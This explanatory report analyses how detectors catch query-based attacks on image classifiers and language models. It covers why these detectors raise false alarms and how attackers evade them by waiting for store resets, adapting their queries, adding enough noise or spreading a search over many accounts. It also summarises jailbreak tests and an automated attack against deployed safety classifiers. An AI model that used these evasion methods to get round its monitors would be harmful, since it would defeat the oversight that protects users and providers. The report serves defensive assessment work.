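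Blacklight also empties its store about once a day to save space. An attacker could stop at every rejection and continue after the next reset. In a simulation on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed 1,092 resets to succeed, or about three years. That delay would deter anyone who needs one particular picture, but someone with 1,000 unrelated pictures could work on all of them at once. They would finish nearly one a day on average, provided the model stayed the same for three years.

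*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers could defeat the detectors of that time, including both of these, by adapting to them.

### Why catching more attacks means more false alarms

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analysed a simplified detector that rounds each of an input's d values to the nearest whole number and flags a query if all the rounded values match those of an earlier query. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to each value.

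The best case for the detector is an input whose values all start in the middle of their rounding intervals. Each value then stays in its interval with probability q = 2Φ(0.5/β) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The query matches only if all d values stay, so

detection rate ≤ 1 − (1 − q^d) × (1 − false-positive rate).

For a picture with 3,072 values, at a false positive rate near zero, this ceiling is 99.8% when β is 0.1 and 7% when β is 0.15. The provider could use wider intervals to catch the wider noise, but then more pictures from honest users would match one another.

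Hooda and colleagues' formula has (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d in place of 1 − q^d. The printed term is the probability that every value leaves its interval, but a single value leaving is enough to prevent a match. Their ceiling is still true, but with thousands of values it is too close to 100% to be a useful limit.

They also prove a more general result for any feature extractor that roughly preserves distances. This result also matters little in practice, because it limits detection only when the noise is about as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures. Their measurements of Blacklight and PIHA, a similar detector from 2023, are more useful. They tested both on up to a million pictures, with many different thresholds. Higher detection always came with more false positives, and wider noise made this trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both detectors did poorly once β exceeded 0.01 (about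 2.5 brightness steps) on a scale from 0 to 1.

False positives also become more likely as the store grows. If two unrelated pictures from honest users match with a probability of one in 100 million, a new picture has a 0.01% chance of matching something in a store of 10,000, but nearly a 10% chance in a store of ten million. The test collections for Blacklight held at most 50,000 pictures, so its false-positive rate on a large service could be well above 0.1%. Keeping a separate store for each account mostly avoids this problem, because each store stays small.

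### Looking at the whole history

Blacklight uses only each query's similarity to the closest earlier one, so an attacker can evade it by keeping every pair of queries just different enough. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores groups of queries instead. Its detector links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are more alike than legitimate queries usually are. Linked queries form a group, whose score is the sum of the similarities along its links.

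Suppose an attacker sends 200 queries, each of which shares 30% of its hashes with its nearest neighbour. No pair reaches Blacklight's threshold of 50%, but the group's 199 links add up to a score of about 60. Two nearly identical holiday photographs that share 95% of their hashes score only 0.95. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores. A neural network then checks whether each of these groups looks like a search, with many variations around one input and then a step to the next. It ignores groups of 15 queries or fewer.

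Across four image collections and six attacks, the detector flagged 96% of attack queries and 0.04% of legitimate ones. It took about 20 queries to detect an attack, compared with five for Blacklight. The adaptive attacks of Feng, Fawaz and colleagues succeeded 4% of the time on average, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. The success rate was higher in some cases. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive version of Square Attack succeeded 20% of the time, partly because it needed fewer than ten queries for some images.

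The same experiments show how much a detection rate depends on the attack. Blacklight flagged 3% of the Boundary Attack's queries on ImageNet in these experiments, which used untargeted attacks, and 95% in its developers' earlier tests, which used targeted attacks. That difference may explain part of the gap. A published rate may therefore not apply to an attack with different settings.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also reset their store every day. They estimate that an attacker who waits for each reset would need 333 days, based on dividing the average attack length of 6,721 queries by the 20 queries the attacker can send before detection. But SurFree, a label-only attack, needed only 167 queries on CIFAR-10, and the detector flagged it after 45, so the same calculation gives about four days.

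### Looking at how the scores change

Some honest users also send near-copies. A security camera may upload a picture of the same empty car park every few seconds. When Li, Zhang and colleagues fed video frames of people's faces to the detectors, Blacklight flagged 31.68% of the frames and the newer detector flagged 0.23%.

The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) uses the model's scores to distinguish attackers from honest users who also send similar queries, such as pictures from a camera. It first groups similar queries, with a threshold low enough to let many honest groups through. For each group of at least 15 queries, it then lists the scores the model gave to one class, in the order the queries arrived. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier replies, so these scores tend to drift, while the scores of camera pictures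 should mostly vary at random around one level. The provider can run this check even if its customers see only labels, because it always has the scores.

To detect drift, they use the Ljung–Box test, which measures how strongly each score resembles the ones before it. In its simplest form, with n scores and a correlation r between each score and the next, it computes

Q = n × (n + 2) × r² / (n − 1).

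For 15 scores with a correlation of 0.7, Q is about 8.9. Random scores would produce a value that high about 0.3% of the time. For a correlation of 0.2, Q is 0.7, which random scores exceed 39% of the time. Lee and colleagues flag a group if this probability is below 2.5%, so even if an honest group's scores are perfectly random, it has about a 2.5% chance of being flagged.

In a mixed stream of queries, the detector caught nearly all the attack queries, usually within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues report a false-positive rate of at most 0.06, but this is an average over five attacks on ImageNet, and the worst case was 0.09. The rate also isn't comparable with those of the other detectors, because it is the share of flagged queries that were honest, while theirs are shares of all honest queries.

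Scores from honest queries can also drift, for instance as it gets dark outside or a lorry slowly fills the frame. The researchers shuffled the camera pictures in the mixed stream, which removed any drift. A separate test kept successive pictures in order and produced no false alarms in 100 sequences for either classifier. This is encouraging, but the result would not be surprising even if the true rate were 2%. The evidence on adaptive attacks is also limited. None succeeded against the similarity check within 50,000 queries, but they were tested on only 20 pictures from each collection.

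### False alarms at ten million queries a day

Because legitimate queries vastly outnumber attack queries, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces many false alarms. On a service with ten million queries a day, the detector would flag 10,000 legitimate queries daily. The table assumes that one attack takes place each day and that the detector flags all of its queries.

| Attack queries | False-positive rate | Honest queries flagged | Share of flags that belong to the attack |
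|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 33% |
| 5,000 | 0.04% | 4,000 | 56% |
| 328 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 3% |
| 328 | 0.04% | 4,000 | 8% |

Li, Zhang and colleagues report that 98% of their detector's flags were correct in a test where one query in a hundred came from an attack. At that rate, this service would receive 100,000 attack queries a day.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the service responds to them. If it only rejects flagged queries, 10,000 honest users lose one reply each. If it bans the accounts, it could lose up to 10,000 customers a day. If people review the flags at one minute each, the work takes 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time reviewers.

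Flags are much easier to handle if the provider counts them by group or account. All 5,000 flags from the attack are for versions of one picture, so one reviewer can deal with them together. If the 10,000 false alarms fall at random on 100,000 customers, each customer gets 0.1 a day on average, and practically nobody gets ten.

Real false alarms, however, tend to cluster among customers who send many similar inputs. If 200 of the customers are shops that each upload 1,000 camera frames a day, and Blacklight flags them at the rate it flagged video frames, those shops alone would produce about 63,000 flags. The detector that looks at whole histories would produce about 460 for the same shops. A provider therefore needs to measure false alarms on its own customers' traffic, and to look separately at customers who have legitimate reasons for sending many similar inputs.

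### Why text is harder

All the experiments above used images. Li, Shan and colleagues left text to future work, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggested building a suitable feature extractor for each new kind of input.

Detection should be easy for some attacks on language models. A random search over a suffix sends thousands of nearly identical prompts. A detector could match the prompts of Best-of-N by converting everything to lower case and tolerating a few misspellings. PAIR and TAP are harder to detect because a model rewrites the whole prompt each time. One version may be a scene from a novel and the next a question from a supposed safety inspector. The versions share a goal, so the detector has to compare meanings. But then it will also match prompts from hundreds of students who ask about the same homework.

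These searches are also short, and some succeed within ten queries, so a detector that waits for 15 similar queries would miss many of them. It would have a better chance if the attacker went on to make other harmful requests from the same account.

Many legitimate customers of a language model routinely send nearly identical queries. A company that sorts support emails may put the same two pages of instructions before every message. A developer may try 50 wordings of one prompt to see which works best, which is a search much like PAIR but with a harmless goal. Similarity alone is therefore a poor reason to act against an account, and the provider needs a second sign, such as repeated blocks by a safety classifier.

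If a company's account serves thousands of people, a store for each account mixes their messages together. The provider can keep a separate history for each person only if the company labels its requests by end user.

### A public test without monitoring

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a large public test of safety classifiers that judged each exchange on its own. Anthropic had trained the classifiers on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. For a week in February 2025, anyone could try to get a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons.

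The test drew 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all the questions. A second came close but had to give the model parts of one answer.

Anthropic notes that the test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to know. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. It says that on a live service it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigate them and update the classifiers.

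Such users would have been easy to spot, because the average participant held nearly 900 chats in a week, all aimed at the same eight questions. The result is therefore some evidence of how long the classifiers alone can withstand determined people, but it gives little indication of how long those people would have kept their accounts. It also covers only one topic and a model that is now old.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a successor system that checks all traffic with classifiers that need little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. In over 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, no attack drew answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The system refused 0.05% of requests in ordinary use. At ten million requests a day, that would be 5,000 refusals, some of them correct.

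*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that defeated safety classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's and 800,000 against OpenAI's, and cost a few hundred dollars each time. It raised many flags on the accounts used, which were exempt from bans.

### Monitoring across interactions

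UK AISI concludes that providers should look for suspicious patterns across their traffic, because better classifiers alone may not stop an attack that adapts to each classifier decision. It adds that OpenAI would probably have banned a standard account after repeated flags.

Repeated refusals are a strong signal of an attack when the classifier rarely refuses ordinary requests. If it refuses 0.05% of them, a customer who sends 100 a day can expect one refusal every 20 days. Ten in one day would almost never happen by chance. A person should still review the requests before anyone closes the account.

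A provider can also store refused requests for much longer than ordinary ones. At 5,000 refusals a day, a year of them is about 1.8 million, less than a fifth of one day's total traffic. An attacker would then gain much less by waiting for the next daily reset. The provider would still lose its record of the queries that passed, so it would see only part of the search. It would also have to justify keeping customers' messages for a year, although storing short descriptions instead of the full text would be less intrusive.

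Counting refusals per account fails when an attacker spreads a search over many accounts. The provider then has to link the accounts, as Anthropic did in the distillation cases through payment methods and timing. A provider can combine these links with a check for similar requests, for example by comparing refused requests across all accounts opened in the same week.

Public statements from 2026 only partly describe what providers do. OpenAI mentions the monitoring of GPT-6 Astra described earlier, and UK AISI reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic developed measures against its attack but does not describe them. An assessor who needs more detail can ask the provider whether it keeps query histories by account, by end user or across all users, how long it keeps them, and what happens after repeated flags.

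An assessor who works for the provider can test the detector by recording the queries from a real attack, mixing them into a day of ordinary traffic and running the detector on the result without letting it block anyone. Repeating the test with the attack sent from 1, 10 and then 100 accounts shows how quickly detection gets worse as the number of accounts grows. The test also shows how many honest customers the detector would have blocked.
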